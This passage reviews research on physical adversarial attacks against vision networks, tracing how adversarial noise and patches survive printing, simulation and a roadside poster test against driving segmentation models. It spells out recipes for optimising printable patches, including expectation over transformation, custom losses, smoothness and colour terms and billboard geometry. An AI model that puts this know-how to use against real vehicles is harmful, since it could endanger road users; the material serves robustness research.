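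Printing also lowered accuracy on the clean pictures, so it is fairer to measure how far the noise pushed accuracy below that of clean pictures in the same form, printed or digital. By that measure, the fast method kept 89% of its digital effect, the basic iterative method 45% and the least-likely class method 14%. Even these figures may be slightly too high, because the sheets included no random noise of the same strength to show how much damage any printed noise would do.

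Kurakin and colleagues attribute the reversal to the subtlety of the iterative noise. An iterative attack often changes colour values by less than the limit and relies on a precise pattern of values, which blur and resampling disturb. The fast method's noise is cruder and, on average, larger. Its size alone may explain part of its advantage, and the experiment does not separate the effect of size from that of subtlety.

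High confidence in a wrong label is a poor guide to whether an attack will survive printing and photographing. The selected pictures, which the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence, survived better than random ones with the fast method but worse with both iterative methods. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that iterative attacks reach such high confidence through finely coordinated changes to the pixels, which the camera then destroys.

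They also applied one change at a time digitally to 1,000 pictures with noise at ε = 16, to see which parts of printing and photographing destroy the attacks. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the successful attacks made with the fast and basic iterative methods, and fewer than 20% of those made with the least-likely class method. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative methods, but no change destroyed every attack.

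Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) repeated the print test in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, using a newer phone, a colour laser printer and another classifier, ResNet-50. They used six pictures, far too few to estimate a rate. The network classified five of the six clean pictures correctly, both as files and as photographs. With PGD noise added, it classified none of the files correctly at any ε, but it classified three of the photographs correctly at each of ε = 2, 4 and 8, and two at ε = 16. If those were among the five it had classified correctly when clean, about half of the attacks failed on paper, much as they did for the basic iterative method in 2016.

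Xu and colleagues consider the printer the main obstacle. They found that PGD needed at most two steps to make the network misclassify all six files. The remaining steps raised the loss on the files further, but this increase did not carry over to the printed images. To fool the network on all six photographs at ε = 4, they had to print and photograph the noise at every step of the optimisation.

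These results weaken the earlier suggestion that plain cross-entropy might help an attack work through a camera because it keeps raising the loss on pixels that are already misclassified. In both experiments, extra confidence or loss in the digital image made the attack little or no more effective after printing. But both tested classifiers, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison for segmentation.

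### What is known for segmentation

A limited literature search found no study that measured how many labels stay wrong after full-image noise made against a segmentation network is printed and photographed. Such a study may exist, but for now the evidence comes from digital tests that imitate single steps of printing and photographing.

In *Physical adversarial examples for semantic image segmentation*, a 2018 Princeton course project, Sehwag made noise that caused PSPNet to label every pixel of a Cityscapes street scene as truck. He then cropped the image at random, warped it to mimic a change of viewpoint, or varied its contrast and gamma (the curve that relates pixel values to brightness). Each of these changes alone broke the attack. The same changes left the segmentation of clean images largely intact, so the fragility was in the noise. When Sehwag optimised the noise over many random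 versions of these changes, it remained effective under them.

Sehwag shows this with example pictures and doesn't report how often the noise failed. Despite its title, the project reports no printed test. The contrast result is still interesting because it differs from the classification tests, where changes in contrast did little to the noise. One possible reason is that Sehwag's noise had to impose one particular wrong label on every pixel. In this respect it resembles the least-likely class method, which was the most fragile of the three. His contrast changes may also have been larger.

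In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) measured how well noise made for a network at one image size works at another. They used DeepLab v2, a segmentation network that can process an image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size with the same weights, and tested it on PASCAL VOC with ε = 8. They used segmentation versions of two attacks from Kurakin and colleagues, the least-likely class method and the fast method. The table gives the IoU under attack as a percentage of the IoU on clean images, so a high number means the attack failed. The first figure is for the least-likely class method and the figure in brackets is for the fast method.

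| Size at which the network was tested | Noise made at 50% | Noise made at 75% | Noise made at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0% (37.3%) | 92.0% (70.5%) | 96.9% (84.8%) |
| 75% | 99.5% (85.5%) | 17.9% (39.7%) | 89.9% (62.2%) |
| 100% | 100.0% (93.6%) | 79.0% (57.9%) | 15.5% (37.7%) |

The least-likely class noise left the network with less than a fifth of its clean score at the size the noise was made for. The noise made for full size left it with 89.9% at three quarters of full size. That change in size is small on a street, where a billboard looks three quarters as large from 40 metres away as it does from 30. Noise from the fast method again did less damage at the size it was made for but kept more of its effect at the other sizes. Noise made for all three sizes at once worked at each of them, leaving the network with between 16.8% and 20.4% of its clean score.

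An experiment with printed images gives some evidence of the same effect, though for an object detector. Arnab and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues, who photographed traffic signs from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, added noise to the photographs and printed them. When tested at both distances, each print fooled the detector only at the distance from which its photograph was taken.

Arnab and colleagues then tested four other changes on the version of DeepLab v2 that combines all three sizes. The least-likely class noise at ε = 8 reduced its IoU from 73.9% on clean images to 15.5%. They altered the attacked images at random before the network received them: JPEG compression at a quality between 50% and 100%, a blur with a width of up to 2, shifts of up to 30 units in hue, saturation and brightness, or conversion to grey. None of these changed the IoU on clean images by more than about 2%. The last column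 of the table shows the drop in IoU that remained after each change, divided by the original drop of 58.4 points, without correcting for the small effect on clean images.

| Change to the attacked image | IoU, noise made without the change | IoU, noise made for the change | Share of the original drop that remained, noise made without the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | n/a | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 47.7% | 19.7% | 45% |
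| Blur | 43.5% | 18.4% | 52% |
| Colour shifts | 33.5% | 15.7% | 69% |
| Grey | 25.2% | 13.6% | 83% |

Image changes weaken the noise in much the same order for segmentation as for classification. Compression and blur, which remove fine detail, each reduced the damage by about half, while colour changes reduced it less. Printing and photographing a picture would apply something like all of these at once, along with a change of size, so noise made without accounting for them would probably lose most of its effect on a segmentation network too. How much would remain is unknown without a test on printed pictures.

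Segmentation of street scenes may be more vulnerable than these PASCAL VOC figures suggest. Arnab and colleagues found that the fast method was unexpectedly strong on Cityscapes. At ε = 32, it left PSPNet with 2.5% of its clean IoU on Cityscapes, compared with 27.9% on PASCAL VOC, and at high values of ε it appeared to beat the iterative attacks. The fast method's noise also survived printing and photographing best in the classification tests. However, noise at ε = 32 is plainly visible, so an attacker who used it would lose the main advantage of full-image noise over a patch.

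Defenders cannot depend on these losses, as the middle column of the table shows. When Arnab and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random versions of a change at each step, the noise became almost as damaging as it had been without the change. But the attacker has to prepare for the right change. When the image was turned grey, noise made for JPEG compression did less damage than noise made with no preparation, leaving an IoU of 50.0% rather than 25.2%. Noise made for grey images worked much better under other changes, leaving an IoU of 17.4% under compression and 22.4% under blur. Arnab and colleagues could not explain why only some preparations carry over to other changes.

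## How is an attack prepared for printing?

Full-image noise is impractical on a street because nobody can print onto the sky or a whole road, and a printer or lens would also weaken it. *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) points out that an attacker could add such noise only from inside the car's software, and that someone with that much access has more effective ways to do harm. Researchers studying physical attacks on segmentation therefore turned to patches, which newer work such as *OmniPatch* (2026) still uses.

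A patch alters fewer pixels than noise spread over the whole image, but it can alter each one much more. A patch of 200 × 400 pixels covers less than 4% of a 1024 × 2048 frame, but the attacker can use any colour inside it, whereas noise with ε = 8/255 changes each colour value by at most about 3% of the scale. A patch can also affect labels outside its edges, and *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives an example of this with PIDNet-L, a fast segmentation network.

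Attackers usually simulate the changes a patch will undergo on the street, such as changes in size and position, while optimising it. A patch optimised at only one size and in one position may work only under those conditions, and strong colours alone do not keep it effective when a camera captures it.

### Averaging over what the camera might record

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named this method expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a distribution T of random changes t, such as rotation, resizing or sensor noise, and optimises the average result over them:

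maximise over x′: E_(t∼T) [ log P(y | t(x′)) ]

Here x′ is the altered image, y is the wrong class the attacker wants, P is the probability the network assigns to y, and E stands for the average. A separate term keeps x′ close to the original. Nobody can compute the average over every possible change, so the attacker samples a few new changes at each step and averages their gradients. Arnab and colleagues and Sehwag used much the same method to prepare noise for compression, blur or a change of viewpoint.

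The gradient has to travel back through each change to reach the pattern. This is easy for rotation, resizing and brightness, because each pixel of the changed image is a weighted sum of the pattern's pixels plus a constant. If an image pixel takes 70% of its colour from one pattern pixel and 30% from another, they receive 70% and 30% of its gradient.

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on Inception v3, the classifier Kurakin and colleagues had used. In a digital test on 1,000 images, the network gave the attacker's chosen class for an average of 96.4% of the random changes. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with optimised surface patterns and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The network labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in only 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in 10. It always labelled ordinary prints of the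 same objects correctly.

Athalye and colleagues report that making an attack robust to a wider range of changes generally requires altering the image more, and that EOT does not guarantee robustness outside the chosen range. They also found, in preliminary experiments, that universal perturbations do not automatically withstand changes such as rotation. Designing a patch for the street therefore requires averaging over both different images and different views of the patch.

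### Building a patch step by step

Nesti and colleagues combine both. For their digital tests they took 250 training images from Cityscapes and started from a patch of random colours. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. Vary the patch's appearance by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the colour range.
2. Resize the patch to between 80% and 120% of its normal size, shift it a random distance from the centre of the frame, and overwrite the image pixels there.
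3. Run the network on the patched image.
4. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the patch's colours, and combine the gradients from different images and random draws.
5. Move the colours in the direction that raises the loss.

In symbols, with x̃ for an image containing the varied and placed patch:

δ_(t+1) = clip( δ_t + α · Σ ∇L( f(x̃), y ) )

This update resembles the PGD step but has no limit ε, so the clip function only keeps the colours in the valid range. The same patch δ is optimised for all the images in the sum. Nesti and colleagues repeated the update for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images.

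Shifts in the patch's position were kept small so that the optimisation would be stable and converge faster. The patch's centre moves by at most half its width and height, so the centre of a 200 × 400 pixel patch stays within 200 pixels of the middle of a frame 2,048 pixels wide. A roadside billboard usually appears further to one side.

The range of sizes, from 80% to 120%, is also narrow. A billboard's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance, so if 100% is its size at 30 metres, this range covers distances from 37.5 down to 25 metres. The range varies in more recent attacks. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which makes patches for the edges of traffic signs, uses an even narrower one, while *Vision Transformers* (2025) goes down to 25%, which corresponds to 120 metres by the same calculation.

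| Attack | Size | Rotation | Brightness | Added noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, flat images | 90–140% | ±22.5° | ±5% of the range | up to 10% |
| Nesti and colleagues, Cityscapes | 80–120% | none | unchanged | 5% |
| *The Outline of Deception* | 90–110% | ±15° | multiplied by 0.8–1.2 | none |
| *Vision Transformers* | 25–125% | ±20° | ±10% of the range | 10% |

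The attacker has to guess these ranges before printing, and guessing too wide a range can weaken the attack. Nesti and colleagues optimised some patches without EOT, always placing them at the centre of the frame. These patches disrupted the segmentation of Cityscapes images more than their EOT patches did, but had almost no effect when displayed on a billboard in the CARLA simulator.

Rossolini and colleagues extend the procedure to two patches, one near the middle of each half of the frame, with about the same total area as a single patch. They also make targeted patches, meant to remove a class such as pedestrian from the label map. This was very hard with one patch. Even with two, they optimised and tested each attack on the same single image, so these targeted patches are of little use against a moving car.

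### A loss for the pixels around the patch

Plain cross-entropy has the same weakness for patches as it has for noise. In preliminary tests, Nesti and colleagues found that pixels that were already wrong obscured the contribution of those that the patch had yet to affect. Their loss leaves out the pixels under the patch and divides the remaining pixels into those that still have the right label and those that are already wrong, and adds up the cross-entropy of each group separately. The gradient used for the update is:

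g = γ · ∇L_correct / ‖∇L_correct‖ + (1 − γ) · ∇L_wrong / ‖∇L_wrong‖

Dividing each gradient by its own length means that neither group can dominate through its size or its large losses. Only γ sets the balance, and in the version that Nesti and colleagues prefer it adjusts itself:

γ = still-correct pixels outside the patch / all pixels outside the patch

If 90% of the surrounding pixels are still correct, their gradient gets a weight of 0.9 and the gradient of the wrong pixels gets 0.1. Once the patch has fooled 40% of them, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. SegPGD also shifts weight towards the fooled pixels, but it does so on a fixed schedule and stops just short of equal weights, whereas here the shift depends on the share of pixels fooled. If a patch fools only nearby pixels, the weight on the correct pixels, γ, stays close to 1, but if it fools most of the frame, most of the weight ends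 up on pixels it has already fooled.

Nesti and colleagues compared their loss, with γ either fixed at values from 0.5 to 1 or self-adjusting, against plain cross-entropy computed with and without the pixels under the patch. They attacked ICNet, a segmentation network fast enough for driving, with a patch of 200 × 400 pixels. Without EOT, every loss converged within about 10 epochs. With EOT, their loss converged after about 25 epochs, while plain cross-entropy was still improving slowly after 200 epochs, which took nearly six hours. If every epoch takes about the same time, 25 epochs take about 45 minutes.

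Every tested value of γ did more damage than plain cross-entropy, in fewer epochs. That includes γ = 1, which ignores the fooled pixels entirely, as DAG does. The exact balance therefore seems less important than keeping the fooled pixels from dominating the optimisation. But this comparison covers one network and one patch size, and in a similar test in CARLA, also on ICNet, only almost all values of γ outperformed cross-entropy.

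Shrestha and colleagues, whose decals are meant to hide vehicles from an aerial camera, count different pixels. Their loss covers only the vehicle, including the part under the decal:

L = average over vehicle pixels of max(0, p_vehicle − τ)

Here p_vehicle is the probability the network assigns to the vehicle class, and the attacker lowers this loss instead of raising it. A pixel stops contributing once its probability falls below the threshold τ. The gradient is also small where the network is very confident, but Shrestha and colleagues found in tests that this did not hinder the attack.

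### Smoothness and printable colours

EOT with resizing and noise does not stop the optimisation from producing a pattern of sharp, unrelated pixels, which a printer and lens would blur. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary material for the paper "Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation"*, describe two further terms that address this. The smoothness term adds up the squared differences between neighbouring patch pixels:

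L_S = Σ_(i,j) [ (δ_(i+1,j) − δ_(i,j))² + (δ_(i,j+1) − δ_(i,j))² ]

In a row of pixels that alternates between black (0) and white (1), every pair of neighbours adds 1 to the penalty's sum. If the stripes are four pixels wide, only one pair in four does, so the penalty falls by three quarters although the contrast is the same. The penalty therefore pushes the optimisation towards broader shapes, which survive blur better.

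The non-printability score penalises colours that the printer cannot reproduce. Sharif and colleagues introduced it in 2016 for adversarial eyeglass frames. In the form that the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) gives, it is:

L_N = Σ_(pixels p) min_(c in C) ‖p − c‖²

C is a list of printable colours, and each pixel adds to the total the squared distance between its colour and the nearest colour in C. Nesti and colleagues instead multiply each pixel's distances to all the colours in C. Both versions are zero when every pixel has a printable colour.

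The attacker then has to balance these terms against the adversarial loss. That loss tends to grow during the optimisation and would soon outweigh the others, so Nesti and colleagues scale each gradient to the same length before applying the weights. They used weights of 1 for the adversarial loss, 0.1 for smoothness and 0 for non-printability, so the non-printability term had no effect in the reported experiments, including the one with a printed poster. They considered that term not strictly necessary for this kind of test, but called smoothness crucial for transfer to the real world.

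### Aiming at a known billboard

Randomly resizing and shifting a patch only roughly imitates how a billboard appears in a passing camera's image. The billboard appears as a distorted rectangle whose shape follows from the scene's geometry, so an attacker who knows which billboard the patch will hang on can replace the random placement with an exact one. Nesti and colleagues call this a scene-specific attack and built it in CARLA, a simulator that supplies the geometry.

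For each training image, the method converts the corners of the patch from positions on the billboard to positions in the street, then to positions relative to the camera, and finally to pixels:

p_camera = T_(world→camera) · T_(billboard→world) · p_billboard

p_image = K · p_camera

Each T combines a rotation and a shift. K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, and a final division by depth makes distant objects appear smaller. With CARLA's default field of view of 90°, a frame 2,048 pixels wide has a focal length of 1,024 pixels. A patch corner 5 metres to the right of the camera and 20 metres ahead then appears 1,024 × 5 / 20 = 256 pixels to the right of the image centre. The software then warps the patch to fit between its four projected corners. The rest of the optimisation, including the random changes of brightness, contrast and noise, is the same as before.

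The geometry also helps in choosing how many pixels the patch should have. Nesti and colleagues found that the attack weakened with too few pixels, which leave little to optimise, and with too many, because each patch pixel then becomes smaller than a pixel of the camera image. They chose 150 × 300 pixels for a patch of 3.75 × 7.5 metres, so each patch pixel is 2.5 cm square. By the formula above, it fills one image pixel at about 26 metres if the billboard faces the camera.

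In return, the attacker must know a good deal:

- the position, size and orientation of the billboard;
- what the street looks like from several viewpoints along the approach (Nesti and colleagues used 150 images for each billboard);
- the position, orientation and lens of the camera for each of those images.

In a real town, this means surveying the site or building a digital model of it. CARLA can import street maps, but someone has to model the objects by hand, accurately enough for the patch to work outside the simulator. The attacker would also have to estimate the height and lens of the target's camera, although varying these during the optimisation might reduce the need for accurate estimates.

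Nesti and colleagues could not use this method for their printed poster because they lacked the geometric information, so the only evidence for it comes from simulation. They made the poster with ordinary EOT instead, using 1,000 images they had recorded from a car's dashboard in their own city. The images had no hand-made labels, so they used ICNet's predictions on the clean images as the correct labels. The patch was 200 × 400 pixels, and each pixel became a 5 mm square on the poster.

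### Accounting for the printer's colours

The simplest way to allow for a printer is to treat its errors as more random variation. For their 3D prints, Athalye and colleagues multiplied each colour channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and shifted it by up to 15% of the range, as well as varying the light. This requires no measurements and suits a printer whose colours differ from one print to the next, as theirs did. But the pattern must then withstand many errors that a particular printer would never make. Athalye and colleagues expected that a more detailed model of the printer's colours would have allowed a fainter pattern.

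Shrestha and colleagues measured the printer instead. They condensed the results from their 216-colour chart to a set of eight printable colours and made that set part of the optimisation. At each step, the software replaces colours outside the permitted set. Two penalty terms also steer the optimisation towards permitted colours, and the main one for colours that stray too far is:

L_gamut = average over pixels of max(0, d − Δ) / Δ

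Here d is the CIEDE2000 distance from a pixel's colour to the nearest permitted colour, and Δ is a tolerance. The other term uses a softened minimum of the distances to the permitted colours, because a strict minimum would give a gradient towards only the nearest colour, even when another is almost as close.

They also apply random print effects within EOT, drawing a new combination of paper reflectance, ink response, glare and lighting at each of the 3,000 steps. The decal starts as an ordinary cargo design, and a smoothness penalty removes fine noise while sparing the design's outlines. With all these restrictions, the optimisation controls only 1,386 values, compared with 196,608 for an unrestricted decal of 256 × 256 pixels in three colour channels.

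The measured colours made the patch printable, at least according to the chart. The median distance from the patch's colours to the nearest printable one was 0.0 with the measured set, compared with 8.0 when Shrestha and colleagues used an evenly spaced set of digital colours. In simulation, limiting the patch to the measured colours also strengthened the attack against some segmentation networks. The chart applies to only one printer and material, so an attacker who changed either would have to measure the colours again.

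### Printing at every step

Xu and colleagues avoid modelling the printer at all and put the real one inside the optimisation. The difficulty is that a printer and camera have no formula, so the attacker cannot compute how a change to the file will change the photograph. Xu and colleagues use a shortcut, the straight-through estimator. They print the current noisy picture, photograph it, run the network on the photograph and compute the gradient there. Then they apply that gradient to the file as if printing and photographing had changed nothing. If d(x + δ) is the photograph of the picture x with noise δ, they treat it as:

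d(x + δ) = x + δ + C

C is the difference between the photograph and the file. It changes with every print, but the gradient calculation treats it as a constant. This shortcut should usually give the estimated gradient the right sign, because a pixel made brighter in the file will normally be brighter in the photograph too. The gradient's size may be wrong, but PGD uses only the sign.

The experiment used the same six pictures, laser printer and phone as the earlier print test. It took 113 sheets, one with clean pictures and 14 for each of the eight combinations of noise limit and method (with or without the shortcut). The table shows how many of the six photographs the ResNet-50 classifier still labelled correctly. With clean pictures, it labelled five correctly.

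| ε (of 255) | One-step attack: file only → with printer | 12-step PGD: file only → with printer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 → 4 | 3 → 2 |
| 4 | 3 → 2 | 3 → 0 |
| 8 | 3 → 1 | 3 → 0 |
| 16 | 2 → 0 | 2 → 0 |

The PGD noise made with the printer at ε = 4, too faint for most people to notice, worked better on paper than in the file. The network still labelled three of the six files correctly. The optimisation had evidently adapted the noise to that printer and camera. Even so, the loss on the photographs was far lower than a digital attack reaches on files. Xu and colleagues suggest that imperfect cropping is one reason, because the shortcut relies on each pixel of the photograph lining up with the same pixel of the file.

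Xu and colleagues took only one photograph of each sheet, so the experiment doesn't show whether the noise would work again from another angle or in different light.

In a second experiment, they used the CARLA simulator instead of a printer. The simulator rendered a faintly altered picture on a screen in the street, but they computed the gradient through a simple perspective transformation instead of the simulator. They measured the attack's effect on an object detector by AP50, the average precision when a predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the true one is at least 0.5. Over 20 scenes, AP50 fell from 43.29% with the unaltered picture to 17.12% at ε = 4 and 4.22% at ε = 8. A patch with no limit on its colours, optimised without the simulator's renderings, only lowered it to 38.73%. A patch may therefore not need to be conspicuous if the attacker can optimise it through an accurate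 copy of the scene, although this result is simulated.

Neither experiment tested segmentation, but the shortcut would carry over, since it needs only a photograph and a loss, and the loss could be computed over a label map. The printing and photography would be harder to justify. An attacker who updated a billboard patch only once per epoch would need 25 posters to match the 25 epochs that Nesti and colleagues needed, and would have to photograph each one from many points along the road. Xu and colleagues propose combining their method with EOT to handle changing conditions, but leave that to future work.

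## How much of the effect remains in simulation and on real streets?

Most of the evidence comes from one group in Pisa. Nesti and colleagues tested patches on Cityscapes photographs, on billboards in the CARLA driving simulator and on a poster beside a real road. The patches degraded segmentation far less in the simulator than on the photographs. The poster visibly changed the labels around it, but the test produced no mIoU figure.

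### Patches pasted into photographs

For the digital test, Nesti and colleagues pasted patches of three sizes, covering about 2% to 9% of the frame, into the 500 Cityscapes validation images. They attacked three networks fast enough for driving (ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet) and the slower PSPNet. Each cell below gives the mIoU for a random patch, a patch optimised without EOT and a patch optimised with EOT, in that order.

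| Network | No patch | 150 × 300 pixels | 200 × 400 pixels | 300 × 600 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.78 | 0.70 / 0.54 / 0.58 | 0.67 / 0.45 / 0.50 | 0.60 / 0.28 / 0.38 |
| BiSeNet | 0.69 | 0.63 / 0.39 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.21 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.05 / 0.19 |
| DDRNet | 0.78 | 0.73 / 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.42 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.09 / 0.45 |
| PSPNet | 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.33 / 0.42 | 0.73 / 0.00 / 0.23 | 0.67 / 0.00 / 0.01 |

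Every optimised patch did more damage than the random one, and every patch made without EOT did more damage than its EOT counterpart. The difference between EOT and non-EOT patches was largest for DDRNet at the largest patch size, where mIoU fell to 0.09 without EOT and 0.45 with it. Nesti and colleagues expected EOT patches to do less damage, because optimisation is easier when the patch never moves or changes.

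PSPNet was by far the most vulnerable network. In their supplementary material, Nesti and colleagues describe its predictions as completely ruined, while the errors of ICNet and DDRNet stayed close to the patch. They did not test PSPNet in the simulator because it is too slow for real-time driving.

The random patch also lowered the scores, by 0.08 for ICNet at the smallest size. Most of that loss probably comes from the pixels that the patch covers. When Rossolini and colleagues repeated the test without scoring those pixels, ICNet had an mIoU of 0.76 with the random patch, only 0.02 below its clean score. Excluding the covered pixels hardly changed how much more the EOT patch lowered the scores than the random patch did. At the smallest size, this difference was 0.12 with the covered pixels and 0.14 without them for ICNet, 0.18 and 0.19 for BiSeNet, and 0.08 and 0.07 for DDRNet.

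### Patches on simulated billboards

Nesti and colleagues then added three billboards to one of CARLA's towns and made new patches for each. The patches measured 3.75 by 7.5 metres, and every scene was set at noon in cloudy weather. The table gives the mIoU for each scene, including results for the scene-specific patches, which the researchers optimised using the billboard's exact geometry.

| Network and scene | No patch | Random | Without EOT | With EOT | Scene-specific |
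|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet, scene 1 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| ICNet, scene 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| ICNet, scene 3 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| BiSeNet, scene 1 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| BiSeNet, scene 2 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| BiSeNet, scene 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| DDRNet, scene 1 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
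| DDRNet, scene 2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| DDRNet, scene 3 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The patches made without EOT were the strongest on the photographs and the weakest here. In six of the nine cases, their score matches the random patch's to two decimals. Kurakin and colleagues found a similar reversal with printed noise. Ranking attacks by digital score can therefore give the wrong order for physical use.

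Nesti and colleagues write that the scene-specific attack beat ordinary EOT in almost all cases. But measured by mIoU, the scene-specific patch did more damage in four cases, the same in four and slightly less in one. This is a modest gain for an attack that requires surveying the street, and it was clear only against BiSeNet in scene 1 and DDRNet in scene 2.

A small drop in mIoU can mask serious errors in some images, because each figure summarises 100 images taken from different viewpoints. Against ICNet in scene 1, the scene-specific patch lowered mIoU by only 0.03 more than the random patch. Yet parts of the sidewalk disappeared from ICNet's label map when the billboard was close to the camera, according to the supplementary material.

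### The fraction that remains

With the simulator standing in for a real camera, the retained fraction for BiSeNet, the 150 × 300 patch and scene 1 is:

without EOT: (0.44 − 0.42) / (0.63 − 0.39) = 0.02 / 0.24 = 8%

with EOT: (0.44 − 0.36) / (0.63 − 0.45) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 44%

We calculated these percentages ourselves, and they compare results from different images and different network weights. The same calculation gives very different values for other networks and scenes.

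| Network and patch | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet, without EOT | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ICNet, with EOT | 17% | 25% | 33% |
| BiSeNet, without EOT | 8% | 0% | 4% |
| BiSeNet, with EOT | 44% | 11% | 6% |
| DDRNet, without EOT | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| DDRNet, with EOT | 63% | 125% | 88% |

Averaging the drops before dividing gives a steadier figure. With EOT, the average drop beyond the random patch was 0.127 on the photographs and 0.047 in the simulator, so about 37% remained. Without EOT, it fell from 0.193 to 0.004, so about 2% remained. EOT clearly preserves more of the effect, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

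Rounding alone makes these percentages uncertain. The published scores have two decimals, so BiSeNet's 44% could be anything from about 37% to 53%. DDRNet's 125% does not mean that the simulator made the patch stronger, because the digital effect used as the denominator was only 0.08.

The patches also took up different shares of the frame in the two tests. The digital patch always covered about 2%. With CARLA's default camera settings, a 3.75 by 7.5 metre billboard facing the camera fills about 14% of the frame from 10 metres away and less than 1% from 40 metres. This difference in size favours the simulated attack at close range and the digital one at long range.

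The simulated effect also looks smaller than it was because the researchers kept all the Cityscapes classes when they scored the simulator images, although some of those classes never appear in CARLA and usually have an IoU of zero. An IoU of zero cannot fall, but it still counts in the average. If five of the 19 classes were missing, BiSeNet's drop of 0.08 would be a drop of about 0.11 in the classes that were present, and the retained fraction would be about 60%. The extra training on simulator images may also have made the networks harder to fool, because the researchers added noise to those images to make up for CARLA's lack of camera noise.

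The simulator also overstated the attack's effect because it loaded the patch as an image file, without the duller colours and blurred edges that printing produces. The losses in these tables come from perspective, size, light and rendering, and a printed billboard would lose some further effect.

### Two patches and chosen errors

A street usually has more than one surface that an attacker could use. On Cityscapes, with the largest patch area and EOT, the paired patches of Rossolini and colleagues reduced ICNet's mIoU to 0.21, compared with 0.43 for a single patch of the same total area. DDRNet's mIoU fell to 0.35 with the pair and 0.53 with the single patch. BiSeNet's fell to 0.20 with the pair and 0.22 with the single patch, but two random patches also lowered its mIoU more than one did (to 0.60, compared with 0.65). Relative to random patches, the pair was therefore slightly less effective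 against BiSeNet than the single patch.

In CARLA, two billboards each carried a full-size patch, which doubled the total patch area. Scene-specific pairs lowered mIoU by an average of 0.072 more than random pairs did, compared with 0.057 for a single patch. The worst case was BiSeNet in scene 1, where mIoU fell from 0.39 to 0.23. EOT pairs lowered mIoU by an average of only 0.010 more than random pairs did, which was less than the effect of a single EOT patch, so the exact geometry mattered with two billboards.

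Rossolini and colleagues also used pairs of patches, in digital tests only, for targeted attacks that erase one class from Cityscapes label maps. They changed road to sidewalk, or replaced the class with the nearest other labels. They first optimised a separate pair for each image, then a single universal pair for all images. The table gives the IoU of the attacked class at the start and end of the optimisation.

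| Class and target | Patches made for | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road → sidewalk | one image | 0.96 → 0.81 | 0.96 → 0.07 | 0.97 → 0.00 |
| Road → sidewalk | all images | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.37 | 0.98 → 0.12 |
| Sidewalk → nearest class | one image | 0.77 → 0.12 | 0.78 → 0.47 | 0.84 → 0.08 |
| Sidewalk → nearest class | all images | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.52 |
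| Pedestrian → nearest class | one image | 0.48 → 0.19 | 0.56 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.26 |
| Pedestrian → nearest class | all images | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.85 → 0.70 | 0.89 → 0.88 |
| Car → nearest class | one image | 0.86 → 0.45 | 0.86 → 0.44 | 0.90 → 0.30 |

Only the universal patches would be of use against a passing car, and they barely affected the segmentation of pedestrians, whereas the universal full-image noise of Metzen and colleagues had hidden most of them. The road-to-sidewalk attack was the only universal attack with a large effect on its target class in more than one network. It worked on DDRNet and partly on BiSeNet. Rossolini and colleagues report no simulated or printed test of any targeted patch, so their work gives little support, even before printing, to the worry that a poster could make pedestrians vanish.

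### The poster beside the road

For the outdoor test, Nesti and colleagues printed an EOT patch, made for their own city's streets, as a poster 1 metre high and 2 metres wide, and a random patch of the same size as a control. They used ICNet with its ordinary Cityscapes weights, which already segmented the local streets well. In their frames, the optimised poster changed the labels over a considerable area around it, while the random one did not. Labels far from the poster stayed the same, and the effect grew as the car approached.

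The test yields no mIoU because nobody had labelled the street images by hand. Nesti and colleagues judged the result by eye and describe it as illustrative in their supplementary material.

Rossolini and colleagues later put a number on individual frames from a drive towards the poster. In software, they painted over the poster with white pixels, ran ICNet on both versions of the frame and compared the labels everywhere else:

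adversarial effect = 1 − (pixels outside the poster with the same label in both versions / all pixels outside the poster)

In the earlier frames, where the car was further away, fewer than 15% of the pixels outside the poster had changed. This percentage cannot be converted to mIoU, which also depends on which pixels are wrong.

The white rectangle is also a weaker control than the random poster, for which Rossolini and colleagues give no such score. The published results therefore aren't enough to calculate what fraction of the effect remains after printing. To fill this gap, someone would only have to photograph the adversarial and random posters from the same positions and label a few dozen frames by hand.

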